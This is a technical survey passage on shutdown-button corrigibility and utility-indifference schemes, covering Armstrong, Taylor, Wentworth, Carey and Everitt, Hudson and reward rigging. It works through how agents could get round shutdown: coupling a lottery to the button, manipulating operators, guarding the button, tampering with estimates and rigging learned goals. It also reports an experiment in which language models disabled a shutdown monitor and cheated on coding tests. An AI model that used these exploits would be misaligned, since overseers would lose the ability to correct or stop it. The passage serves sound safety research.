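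They also suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five of their requirements. Holtman proves that a fuller version of his agent meets all five in a large set of model universes, under assumptions that include some loss of utility from tampering with the button. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, reports that workshops on the problem produced no really good idea, though the participants included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

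## Conditioning on a random event the agent cannot affect

The correction in the 2015 paper adapts an older scheme that the lottery device can't exploit. Stuart Armstrong's 2010 technical report *Utility indifference* (not the Arbital article of the same name) puts a random event between the button and its effect, so that a press nearly always shuts the agent down but occasionally fails at random. Armstrong's scheme sets the value of shutdown using the cases where a press fails, whereas the 2015 correction uses the cases where nobody presses the button.

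### Matching worlds by their history

Armstrong imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would take control of the guard first. In an online explanation of the scheme, Armstrong assumes the AI has a 1% chance of failing if it rebels and ignores the guard, and a 2% chance if it also takes control of the guard, since a more complicated plan can go wrong in more ways. An AI that values an explosion exactly as much as a successful rebellion would therefore ignore the guard, who could then blow it up.

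The designers have to arrange this without knowing what the AI wants. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that equals 1 if the explosives go off and 0 if they fail. Armstrong first proposed taking the average utility of all the X = 0 worlds, subtracting that of all the X = 1 worlds, and adding the difference to the utility of every X = 1 world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that extra information could make the averages unequal again. His example has four equally likely worlds, in two pairs with different histories before X.

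| World | Original utility | One correction for all | Separate correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, explosives fail | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| History A, explosion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| History B, explosives fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History B, explosion | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a single correction, both values of X are worth 1 on average. But if the AI learns that it is in history A, an explosion is worth 1 and a failure 2, so it has an incentive to disarm the explosives. In history B, it prefers that they go off.

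The last column shows Armstrong's solution. He groups together all the worlds that have the same history up to X. If U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the X = 1 and X = 0 worlds in a group E, the new utility v is

v = u if X = 0

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) if X = 1

Both halves of each group now have the same average. Nothing the AI learns before X can change this, because the two halves are identical until then, and any evidence that rules out one half also rules out the other. Armstrong concludes that the AI's decisions before X don't depend on the probability of an explosion, so the designers can make that probability as close to 1 as they like.

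He recommends a quantum measurement because its probabilities stay constant and the AI can't predict the result. If the AI knew the explosives would go off, there would be no X = 0 worlds left to average, and the correction would divide zero by zero.

### The ticket and the detonator

The fair lottery comes from the discussion of that online explanation. A commenter there argued that someone indifferent to dying would buy a ticket and arrange to die if it lost, because the correction would then raise the value of death to 99.

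Armstrong replied that the agent can only set off the detonator. The explosives then go off or, very rarely, fail, but the ticket has already lost in both cases. The correction therefore makes death worth −1, the same as surviving with a losing ticket. The commenter agreed and withdrew the objection.

The plan with the second agent and the midnight deadline failed for the same reason. It used the attack itself as the event X, but the agent had made the attack depend on the draw. Armstrong's X has to be a random event that happens after the attack begins and determines whether it succeeds.

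### The probabilities the agent acts on

Benja Fallenstein restated Armstrong's scheme in 2014 in the notation of the corrigibility paper. After a press, the shutdown signal either arrives or, with a tiny probability, is blocked. The agent's utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button or the signal is blocked

U = U_S + E[U_N | press, blocked; a1] − E[U_S | press, arrives; a1] if the signal arrives

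The two shutdown averages cancel, as they did in the 2015 scheme, but they leave a different bonus behind. A press is now worth E[U_N | press, blocked; a1] whether or not the signal arrives, so the agent ranks its first actions by

Pr(no press; a1) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + Pr(press; a1) × E[U_N | press, blocked; a1]

The formula uses the correct probability of a press. The agent's only mistake is to act as if the signal could never arrive after a press, so it assigns all the probability of a press to the rare cases where the signal is blocked. Suppose the agent plays the fair lottery with a device that presses the button after a loss, and one signal in a thousand is blocked.

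| Case | Normal utility | True probability | Weight in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, no press | 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss, press, signal arrives | not counted | 0.98901 | 0 |
| Loss, press, signal blocked | −1 | 0.00099 | 0.99 |

Armstrong's correction gives playing a score of 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, the same as not playing, because it moves the probability of the cases where the button is pressed to other losses. The conditional correction gives a score of 99 because it spreads that probability over the cases where the button is not pressed, which are all wins.

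If the blocking is independent of everything else, the score is the average normal utility of an agent whose button never works. One participant in a later discussion explained that after each press, the designers toss a coin that lands heads once in a billion times, and they shut the agent down unless it lands heads. The agent plans as if the coin will land heads. The objective is still conditional, but the agent can't make the condition depend on the lottery, so their covariance is 0.

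Fallenstein also noticed that the formula is undefined for a first action that makes a press impossible, since there are then no pressed cases to average. The suggested fix was to shut the agent down only when either the button press or the random event happens without the other. If the random event is a rare fault, the agent continues when there is neither a press nor a fault, or when there are both, and it maximises its average utility over those cases.

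Fallenstein warned that the agent would still be acting on the wrong probabilities after this repair. A worse problem is that including a random event in the condition doesn't stop the agent from exploiting whatever else the condition contains. With a fault rate of one in a thousand, the cases in which the agent continues include nearly all the wins but only one loss in a thousand, so the lottery with the device scores about 90.

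### Delegating the press to a subagent

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor suspected that an agent could still exploit Armstrong's scheme if it delegated the work and stopped watching. In her example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a subagent and goes to sleep. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, all amounts equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also always make 42 staples, and it can press a button that changes the AI's goal to staples.

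If the subagent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. If the AI instead tells it to press the button when it receives 5 units or fewer, the unpressed cases average 8 paperclips. Under the conditional correction, a press is also worth 8, which is the 42 staples plus a bonus of 8, minus the 42 staples the AI expected. The plan therefore scores 8, although it produces paperclips only half the time.

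Armstrong replied that his bonus comes from the cases where someone presses the button and the change of goal fails. In those cases, the subagent has between 1 and 5 units and makes 3 paperclips on average. The plan scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so the AI gains nothing from it. Taylor accepted this, then showed that an agent which sleeps after its first move behaves exactly like a paperclip maximiser that believes the button will fail.

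### If the agent can affect the random event

All this depends on the agent being unable to influence whether the signal is blocked. Otherwise, as Fallenstein pointed out, it can make sure the button is pressed whatever happens and build a device that lets the signal through unless the ticket wins. The ticket then wins in every case where the button is pressed and the signal is blocked, so the lottery scores 99 again.

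Even a very small influence over the event is enough. Suppose the button is always pressed and the signal is normally blocked once in a billion times. If the agent can raise this to ten in a billion after a win, the lottery scores about 8.2, the same as with a device that misses one loss in ten. Again, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so making the event rarer doesn't prevent the exploit. It may even make tampering harder to notice, because people would have to wait a very long time to see that such rare failures had become ten times as common.

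An agent might also tamper with the estimates that determine its compensation. In *Example of double indifference*, the agent can replace the module that calculates its expectations before people change its utility function. The old utility is 1 if a later coin toss lands heads, and the new one is 1 if it lands tails. With accurate estimates, both have an expected value of 0.5, so the compensation is 0. If the agent installs a module that is certain of heads, the compensation becomes 1 − 0 = 1, and the agent's true expected total rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The agent has this incentive even if it cannot affect the coin toss. Armstrong acknowledged the incentive in his exchange with Taylor.

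### Bets at any odds

Even when everything works as intended, an agent under Armstrong's scheme acts as if the signal from its button could not arrive, though it almost certainly will. Fallenstein imagines the agent offering a businessperson a bet. The agent will have its button pressed. If the signal arrives, the agent will hand over everything it owns, and if the signal is blocked, the businessperson will pay it ten times as much. If one signal in a thousand is blocked, the agent loses about 99% of its wealth on average. Fallenstein's own example uses a chance of one in 10^100. The agent makes the bet anyway because its score counts only the case where the signal is blocked.

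This bet also gives the agent a reason to press the button. The agent's probabilities are wrong only after a press, so it would correctly judge the bet to be terrible if the button stayed up. Anyone willing to take such a bet can therefore create the incentive to cause a press that the scheme was supposed to remove. Hiding the measurement wouldn't help, because people can settle the bet by checking whether the agent has shut down.

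Armstrong accepts that the agent will bet at any odds against ever changing its goal. He said as early as 2010 that indifferent AIs would have weaknesses that others lack. The weakness matters even when no one offers the agent a bet. Suppose the agent could run a chemical plant slightly more cheaply by removing the controls that would keep the plant safe without the agent. It would remove them, because its score leaves out the cases where it is shut down, including any accident that follows.

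### Sane bets and indifference

The example of the courier between Northland and Southland showed that two principles conflict. The first favours the act with the higher expected utility when two acts make the event equally likely. The second favours an act that does better whether or not the event happens. Armstrong's scheme violates one of these principles, and the conditional correction violates the other.

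The agent with the conditional correction accepts the bet that risks losing a million paperclips if the button is pressed in order to gain one. Armstrong's agent refuses the bet because it counts the cases where the button is pressed at their full probability, and in those cases it loses the million paperclips whether or not the signal is blocked. Armstrong's agent therefore follows the first principle on bets about the press.

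It must therefore violate the second. Suppose someone promises the agent 1 paperclip, worth 1 utility, if the button is pressed. The programmers will press it with probability 10%, and the agent can guarantee a press by giving up 0.1 utility. If it leaves the button alone, it gets 1 after a press and 0 without one. If it interferes, it gets 0.9 and −0.1, which is worse in both cases. But its expected utility is 0.9 if it interferes and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it interferes. Armstrong conceded in 2010 that a reward for dying would change the agent's preferences. His agent is indifferent to the shutdown that follows a press, but not to a press's other possible effects.

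One reader of the impossibility proof suggested that the agent could avoid the contradiction by choosing at random between its two best options, so that it favoured neither country. The contradiction remains because the two principles still rank the original four options in a circle, and adding the random choice as a fifth option doesn't change how those four compare.

Another reader doubted whether the first principle is desirable. In the reader's example, an AI can raise human intelligence through careful trials, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. A press of the shutdown button is almost impossible under either plan, so the first principle favours the virus. The objection also applies to Armstrong's agent, because a press that never happens can't lower its score and the virus delivers the benefits sooner. Removing the agent's incentive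 to avoid shutdown doesn't make it respect the judgement of the people who hold the button.

### Effective disbelief

In the 2010 discussion, another commenter asked why Armstrong didn't set the AI's initial probability of X = 1 to zero, which seemed to have the same effect. Armstrong preferred to change the utility because an AI with false beliefs might discover what its designers had done and try to undo it. Also, if an explosion failed to destroy the AI, it would have to make sense of an event it considered impossible.

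The commenter then realised that the guard might still be in trouble. Even an AI that ignores the explosives would avoid alarming a guard who could phone the power station. It might cooperate until it could defeat every countermeasure except the explosives. Armstrong replied that this could at least give people some time, and agreed that explosives weren't the ideal example.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour effective disbelief and prove when two ways of producing it are equivalent. Let R be the agent's reward and Z the event it should ignore. One agent maximises R as if Z were impossible. The other has accurate beliefs, but receives R only if Z doesn't happen and a constant c if it does. The second agent's expected reward is

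c × Pr(Z) + Pr(not Z) × E[R | not Z]

If the agent can't change the probability of Z, the first term and the multiplier are the same for every policy. Its choice then depends only on E[R | not Z], which is what the first agent maximises, and the value of c makes no difference. In the earlier examples, leaving out the division by Pr(C) changed an agent's behaviour only because the agent could alter that probability.

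The running example is a robot at a concert venue. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can tell who is an adult by appearance with two-thirds accuracy. It can give a visitor a wristband, refuse one, or check the visitor's ID, which loses it 1 point. In 1% of cases a human also checks, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point for it. The robot later earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It gives everyone a wristband because this earns about 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance.

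Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by counting the rewards only when the human checks. The robot then acts as if every decision will be checked, and its expected rewards are

| Robot's first action | Visitor looks adult | Visitor looks underage |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Refuse a wristband | 0 | 0 |
| Check ID | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The robot now gives wristbands only to visitors who look adult, even though a human still checks just one visitor in a hundred.

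The theorem requires only that the agent can't change the probability of Z, which doesn't rule out coupling. Suppose the agent can choose which side of the earlier coin, worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, will trigger Z, and must choose before the toss. The probability of Z is one half either way, but choosing tails raises E[R | not Z] from 5 to 10. Both agents in the theorem would choose tails, since the proof shows only that they behave alike, not that they behave safely. To block the exploit, designers also have to stop the agent from choosing which outcomes Z occurs with.

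### Oracles whose answers are sometimes erased

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still do harm, because people act on them. Suppose someone asks an oracle to forecast next year's price of a share and scores the forecast by how close it comes. If nobody reads the forecast, the price will be 100, give or take 10. If people read a forecast of 50, they will panic and sell until the price is exactly 50, so the oracle minimizes its error by predicting 50.

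In 2010 Armstrong suggested sending an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone could read them. He later developed this into a design in which the oracle's score depends on its answer only if the answer is erased, and is a constant if people read it. A machine keeps a hidden copy of the answer and compares it with what happens. This is effective disbelief, with "someone reads the answer" as Z. The oracle predicts a price of about 100, because a forecast of 50 that nobody reads would be wrong by about 50.

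The design has drawbacks even when it works. The oracle describes what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it is a poor guide when reading the answer would substantially change the outcome. Its owners also have to do without every answer they score, and if erasures are rare, they will wait a long time for feedback.

If the oracle can predict whether its answer will be erased, its incentive to answer accurately weakens. When it knows that people will read its answer, every answer earns the same reward, so it has no reason to give an accurate one or to avoid a harmful one. Deciding the erasure with a quantum process that runs only after the oracle has answered prevents it from making this prediction.

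Influence over the erasure is more dangerous. Suppose one answer in a thousand is erased, an erased answer earns up to 1 for accuracy and typically earns 0.5, and a read answer earns 0. The oracle can expect 0.0005 per question. If it could guarantee erasure, it could expect 0.5, a thousand times as much. Raising the reward for read answers to 1 would reverse the incentive, because the oracle would then prefer people to read its answers. No fixed reward for read answers suits every question, just as no fixed value of shutdown suited an agent with changing prospects. The oracle might also arrange for its forecast to be erased only when it was about to come true.

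Designers also need to score each question separately. An oracle that maximized its total score over many questions could use an answer that people read to persuade them to erase more of its later answers.

### A claim to have solved the switching problem

In 2025 a commenter claimed that a version of Armstrong's scheme fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals. The comment was on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post about the problems discussed in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The commenter had found the idea independently in a few minutes and wondered why the book treated goal switching as an open problem.

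In the example, Bob and Alice are walking around London. Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device records Bob's location and adjusts his pay so that his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason to press the button or take it from Alice. He also won't spend even one extra minute on a route that keeps him close to both places.

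This is almost the same as Holtman's correction, since it compares Bob's prospects at the moment of the press. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a similar result for a change at a fixed time. They show that the agent acts optimally for its old reward before the change and for its new reward afterwards. They add that such an agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, and suggest making the correction slightly incomplete so that the agent has a reason to keep it.

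The scheme resists coupling if the device has enough information. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a traffic jam that delays Bob by 40 minutes, and he has a friend press the button whenever there is one. If the device has information about the jam, it includes the 40 minutes in its calculation and Bob gains nothing. If it has only the average delay of 20 minutes, it pays him as though he had lost 20. His average delay then counts as 10 minutes instead of 20, so he has a reason to hire the friend. The commenter suggests that an actuary could calculate the payment afterwards, with full knowledge of what happened. That would remove Bob's incentive, but the actuary would have to know everything that could have influenced whether the button was pressed.

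Much of the surrounding discussion was about whether the 2015 results depend too heavily on treating agents as maximisers of expected utility. Some participants argued that they do, and another replied that a clever trick within that framework might still be easier than building a useful agent without it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* expresses regret that the researchers framed the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. They wanted an AI that would keep learning what people prefer without manipulating them or removing their means of correcting it.

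Bob falls short of that. If the battery in his radio receiver were about to die, he wouldn't stop for a minute to replace it, because the stop would cost him £1 and he expects to earn the same whether or not Alice's signal reaches him.

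## Replacing the condition by an intervention

Bob would have a reason to look after his radio if his score always gave some weight to doing well after a press. Designers can arrange this by fixing a weight for each button state in advance. But this brings back the lottery exploit unless they also change how the agent supposes that the button is pressed.

### Fixed weights

The idea began as a way to make an agent disregard one channel of its influence. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. The agent treats the button as independent of its action, but bases the probability of a press on its actual behaviour.

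In one example, an AI can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads people to press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the AI earns 1 per paperclip. If the button is pressed, it earns 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first, and nothing for making paperclips. The only stable choice is to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips the other half, which gives each of these two options a score of 5. In reality the AI earns nothing, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does.

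Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* also makes the variable artificially independent of the action, by a different formula. The simplest version fixes the weights outright. Let B be the state of the button, U_b the utility that the agent should pursue in state b, and q(b) the weight of that state. The agent chooses the policy π, a plan for what to do after each observation, that maximises

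Σ_b q(b) × E[U_b | do(π), B = b]

Armstrong calls this the evidential counterfactual. The Arbital agent with weights of 75% and 25% was an example, and the 2015 correction amounts to putting all the weight on the unpressed state.

Taylor showed the problem with a simpler version of the paperclips and staples example. The AI itself receives the 1 to 10 units of material, decides whether to press the button, and then turns each unit into one object of the right kind. Each goal has a weight of one half. If the AI decides by tossing a coin, it scores 5.5, the average amount of material. Its best policy is to press only when it receives 10 units. The pressed cases then average 10 and the unpressed cases average 5, so the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, even though the AI still makes 5.5 objects on average.

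The best draw happens one time in ten but now counts for half the score. In general, the formula multiplies the probability of each case in state b by q(b) / Pr(B = b), which here is 5 for the pressed cases and about 0.56 for the others. If the AI instead pressed the button for all amounts from 6 to 10, the two averages would be 8 and 3, and the score would be 5.5 again, because the true probability of a press would be one half and both weights would equal 1.

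For the fair lottery, suppose both states have weight one half and the second utility is 0 regardless of the draw. If a device presses the button after a loss, the unpressed cases are all wins, so the score is 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.5.

### Setting the button from outside

Taylor knew of only one remedy, which was to replace B = b with do(B = b):

Σ_b q(b) × E[U_b | do(π), do(B = b)]

The agent's device sets the button by the rule "pressed if the ticket loses". As Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) explain in *Agent Incentives*, the intervention do(unpressed) replaces that rule with a constant, so the button's position no longer carries information about the draw. The ticket still wins 1% of the time, so the lottery is worth 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 with or without the device. If the device costs anything, the agent won't build it. In the example with the material, both halves of the score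 average 5.5 under every rule for pressing the button.

Treating the agent's own act as an intervention didn't help earlier, because the draw could still affect the button through the device. Intervening on the button itself removes that effect. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that conditioning and intervening give different results when one cause determines two variables. Here, the draw determines both the button's position and the payout.

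*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth 2024) gives the two halves of the formula to separate subagents. One maximises the normal utility under do(unpressed), and the other maximises the shutdown utility under do(pressed). The AI takes an action only if both agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action. Each subagent is sure that the button will be in the state it assumes, so Wentworth expects them to agree to give control of the AI to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, the shutdown subagent would veto creating a machine that pursues only the normal goal and ignores the button.

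A commenter thought that the two would still conspire to manipulate the button, and gave an example with three equally likely scenarios. People press the button in the first and leave it alone in the second, and both utilities are 0 in each. In the third, the AI controls the button, the normal utility is 6 and the shutdown utility is −6.

| What the subagents agree to do in the third scenario | Normal utility, given no press | Shutdown utility, given a press |
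|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 |
| Leave it alone | 3 | 0 |

Both subagents prefer to leave the button alone, so they have a joint plan for controlling it. Wentworth replied that the calculation used ordinary conditional averages. Under the interventions, each subagent averages over all three scenarios, so the normal utility is 2 and the shutdown utility is −2 whatever they agree to do, and neither can gain from the plan. The commenter accepted this.

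The intervention has to cover the whole objective. Another commenter on Wentworth's proposal recalled an older scheme by Nate Soares that uses interventions only for the compensation:

U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody does

If shutdown is worth 0, this gives watching the toss a score of 5 and building the arm a score of 7.5, as does the correction that averages over all the cases. The agent therefore still builds the arm.

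### Events that force or block the button

Nothing in the world corresponds to setting a button without a cause. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes how designers could come close with a three-sided die that the agent can neither see nor influence. With a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, the mechanism pushes it down by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is

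- q × U_a if the mechanism blocks the button;
- (1 − q) × U_b if the mechanism forces it down;
- 0 in all other cases.

Here U_a is the normal utility and U_b the shutdown utility. The expected value is ε times the weighted sum under the two interventions, so ε doesn't affect any choice. The formula conditions on the die's result, which is the same as intervening on it because the die has no causes within the model.

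If ε is one in a thousand and the agent builds the device for the lottery, the device still pushes the button after a loss. In the blocked cases, the button doesn't move and the ticket still loses 99% of the time, so the lottery is worth 0.

Until the time of the possible press, the agent pursues a mixture of the two goals. Taylor expects it to collect resources and postpone important decisions, since it will soon learn which goal to pursue. It has no reason to push the button or guard it, because doing so makes no difference in any case that counts toward its objective. Armstrong's rare failures also protect an agent against coupling, but they occur only after a press, whereas Taylor's mechanism can act whether or not anyone touches the button.

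### People whose press fails

Yudkowsky pointed out a problem with this design. If people push the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the agent by other means, perhaps with bombs. The agent's normal utility counts in those cases, so it has a reason to prevent this resistance, for instance by manipulating people beforehand.

Suppose that undisturbed work is worth 10, that people will want to stop the agent half the time, and that they will reduce the value of its work to 0 if the button fails. The agent can give up 1 unit of value to manipulate people into never wanting to stop it.

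| Average of the normal utility | Leave people alone | Manipulate them |
|---|---|---|
| Given that the button stays up | 10 | 9 |
| Under do(unpressed) | 5 | 9 |

The conditional objective avoids this fault because, in the cases where the button is not pressed, people were content to leave it alone. The intervention also includes the half of the cases in which people wanted to press it. It stops the agent from using the link between the random draw and the button, but it also breaks the link between people's wishes and the button, which the designers wanted to keep.

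One could tell people not to use bombs when the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. *Stop button: towards a causal solution* proposes intervening earlier in the chain, by setting the variable "human wants to press the button" instead of the button itself. In the resulting hypothetical world, people who don't press the button are content, so they don't resort to bombs.

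A critic of this proposal imagined the AI preparing to kill everyone while the horrified humans reach for the button. The AI locks the doors and explains that their wish to press it doesn't count, because its own behaviour caused that wish. The objective covers only wishes that have no cause, and no such wishes exist. Another participant suggested a broader hypothetical, covering every course of events in which a human at some point tries to press the button. This brings back some of the wishes that have causes, but it also raises again the question of which causes the agent should be free to influence.

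### Planning for almost impossible cases

The agent with the die ignores nearly all the cases that will actually happen. In the cases it counts, the button's position is unrelated to what people do, so the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose people push the button half the time, both utilities count money, q is one half and ε is again one in a thousand. Someone offers to pay the agent 2 if the button's position doesn't match what people did, and the agent must pay 1 if it does. The agent values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and accepts. The true chance of a mismatch is one in a thousand, so the agent loses about 0.997 on average.

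Taylor traces both the bad bets and the manipulation to this neglect of the likely cases, and doubted in 2016 whether any scheme could avoid these problems. The objection about bets came up again in the later discussion of Wentworth's proposal, along with a concession that a corrigible agent (one that accepts correction) may have to be inefficient somewhere. Wentworth would first try adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs, whose only goal is to make money on the AI's internal bets. Its trades should bring the AI's odds back to realistic values, but Wentworth did not know whether they would also restore an incentive to influence the button.

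Other commenters doubted that one could keep a subagent certain of something false without disrupting the rest of its reasoning. Wentworth answered that the intervention is partly in how the subagent plans. A causal decision theorist also evaluates acts in a modified model without believing that the model describes the world. That answers the worry about beliefs, but the subagent would still make the bets, since they follow from how it plans.

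The subagents neglect the upkeep of the button in the same way. Both want an accurate reading of its position, because each expects the reading to favour it, but neither expects people to affect that position. The commenter who had suspected a conspiracy predicted that the subagents would lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could obstruct the view, cut the wires or press the button. Wentworth acknowledges that the proposal doesn't attempt to make the AI protect the button or the people who operate it.

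### The need for a causal model

To compute an intervention, the agent has to know which way the causal arrows point, and it may not be able to learn this from observations alone. With a perfect device, the button is unpressed exactly when the ticket has won, and this would be equally true if the button controlled the draw. An agent whose model had an arrow from the button to the draw would calculate that do(unpressed) makes the ticket certain to win, and would again score the lottery at 99.

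The agent also needs to identify the right variable. Wentworth lists several ways this could fail: the subagents might disagree about what counts as a press, they might define it differently from the operators, or their definition might change as they learn more about the world. *Stop button* requires a model modular enough to contain a separate variable for a person's wish, which is much harder to locate than a variable for a switch.

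Intervening on the physical button also causes problems if another machine has simulated the button and acted on the result. The intervention leaves the simulation unchanged, so the agent faces the usual difficulties of CDT in Newcomb's problem. Wentworth suggests following FDT and intervening on every simulated instance of the button as well.

Taylor's die avoids part of the problem. The blocked and forced presses really happen, so the agent can predict their results as it would those of any other event, and the designers don't need to give it a correct diagram. But the designers have to build a mechanism that nothing else can influence, and they will rarely see it operate.

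### Proofs about causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove what an objective of this kind can guarantee. Their version, causal indifference, intervenes on the human's instruction H, where 1 means continue and 0 means shut down. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N is the normal utility and R_S is −k if the system keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

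- the system, including any subagents, always shuts down under do(H = 0);
- the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than shutting down;
- shutting down at any point would do no harm on balance.

If some policy can obey, and the best policies for large k satisfy the second and third conditions, then causal indifference with a large enough k yields a shutdown instructable policy. To illustrate the proof, suppose that normal utility always lies between −10 and 10, and that a policy fails to shut down after 1% of instructions. That policy scores at most 10 − 0.01k, while an obedient policy scores at least −10, so the obedient policy scores higher if k exceeds 2,000. The model has only finitely many policies, so a single large enough k works for all of them.

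The corresponding result for the 2015 correction is weaker, because it guarantees obedience only for instructions that occur under the policy and requires the assumption that the agent's first action leaves obedience possible. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button may build a subagent that can't be switched off. Under causal indifference, the agent would lose k in the do(H = 0) half of the score for building that subagent.

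Both results assume that the human remains vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human does not. The human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and asks for what they want unless the AI manipulates them. Manipulation earns the AI a small reward directly. A causally indifferent AI manipulates the human to get this reward and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. This leaves the human with an expected utility of −1/4, when shutdown would have given 0. The intervention removes any gain from changing the instruction, but gives the AI no reason to avoid changing it as a side effect.

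Shutdown instructability doesn't by itself rule out coupling, either. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so a policy that provokes a request after every losing ticket can still be shutdown instructable. Protection against the lottery exploit comes from the interventions in the objective.

Causal indifference is a special case of a method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The agent counts the effects of an action only along chosen causal paths, and the remaining variables behave as they would have after a baseline action. If the designers block the path from the agent to the button and set the baseline to building nothing, the device can't change the lottery's score. The designers have to choose a sensible baseline.

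*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) replaces the impossible intervention with something the agent could do. The agent can refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown request, without penalty. For each action, it receives the long-run reward it would expect if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. It receives this reward before the action takes effect and cares about no later reward. Hudson proves that such an agent accepts updates and, until the first request, performs as well as one with the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent's goals themselves, and that an action has the same consequences whichever goal motivates it.

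The agent gains nothing from the lottery device when the condition is replaced by an intervention. If the device sends a shutdown request after a loss, the agent's reward still depends on what would happen if the agent refused, and in that case it would be holding a losing ticket. Supposing that the agent refuses is a supposition about its own choice, so it doesn't exclude the losing draws.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to pass programming tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. They cheated about as often in both cases. This is evidence that models can follow such a goal when told to,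 though the experiment didn't test whether they would exploit a lottery.

The bombs could return in this scheme if refusing an update had consequences. People who saw an AI refuse a shutdown request would probably try something else, and a realistic forecast of the reward after refusal would include their reaction. The agent would then have a reason to pacify them in advance, even though it intended to accept the request.

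## Rewards that depend on events: rigging and influencing

A shutdown button selects between two goals, and designers may want other events to select goals too. A household robot might cook or clean depending on its owner's wishes, or learn its goal gradually from people's reactions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that an agent's current values can conflict with the values it is about to learn, giving it a motive to manipulate the selection.

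The manipulation can be simple. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of an online forum. The bot earns rewards for admitting authorized users, whom it identifies by asking for a password, so it can earn more by telling people the password. In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, a robot can choose its goal with a lever. It cooks two pizzas, then walks across the room and sets the lever to "cooking" so that the pizzas count toward its goal.

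### Changing the average and choosing the cases

Armstrong and O'Rourke represent an event X by an indicator I_X, which works like the earlier 1_C but can also lie between 0 and 1 if the agent's complete history leaves the matter uncertain. X is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected value of I_X at any point:

E[I_X | h, π] = E[I_X | h, π′] for every partial history h and all policies π and π′

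Otherwise X is riggable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends the definition to learning processes, which give each possible reward function a probability after each complete history. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives an average reward function for each history. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected value of this average.

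They also define a stricter property. Let μ stand for the environment, meaning the rules that determine what the agent will observe after each action. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed probabilities Pr(R | μ) satisfy

Pr(R | h) = Σ_μ Pr(R | μ) × Pr(μ | h)

for every reward function R and complete history h. The facts about the environment then settle which reward is right, and the agent can only find out what they are.

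In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 to the child, while medicine is worth 1.

| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
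| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the first case, both parents reveal the same fact. In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, the probability of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the average. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Then asking the mother makes banking the right goal for certain, while asking the father does the same for medicine, and no fixed Pr(R | μ) can give both results.

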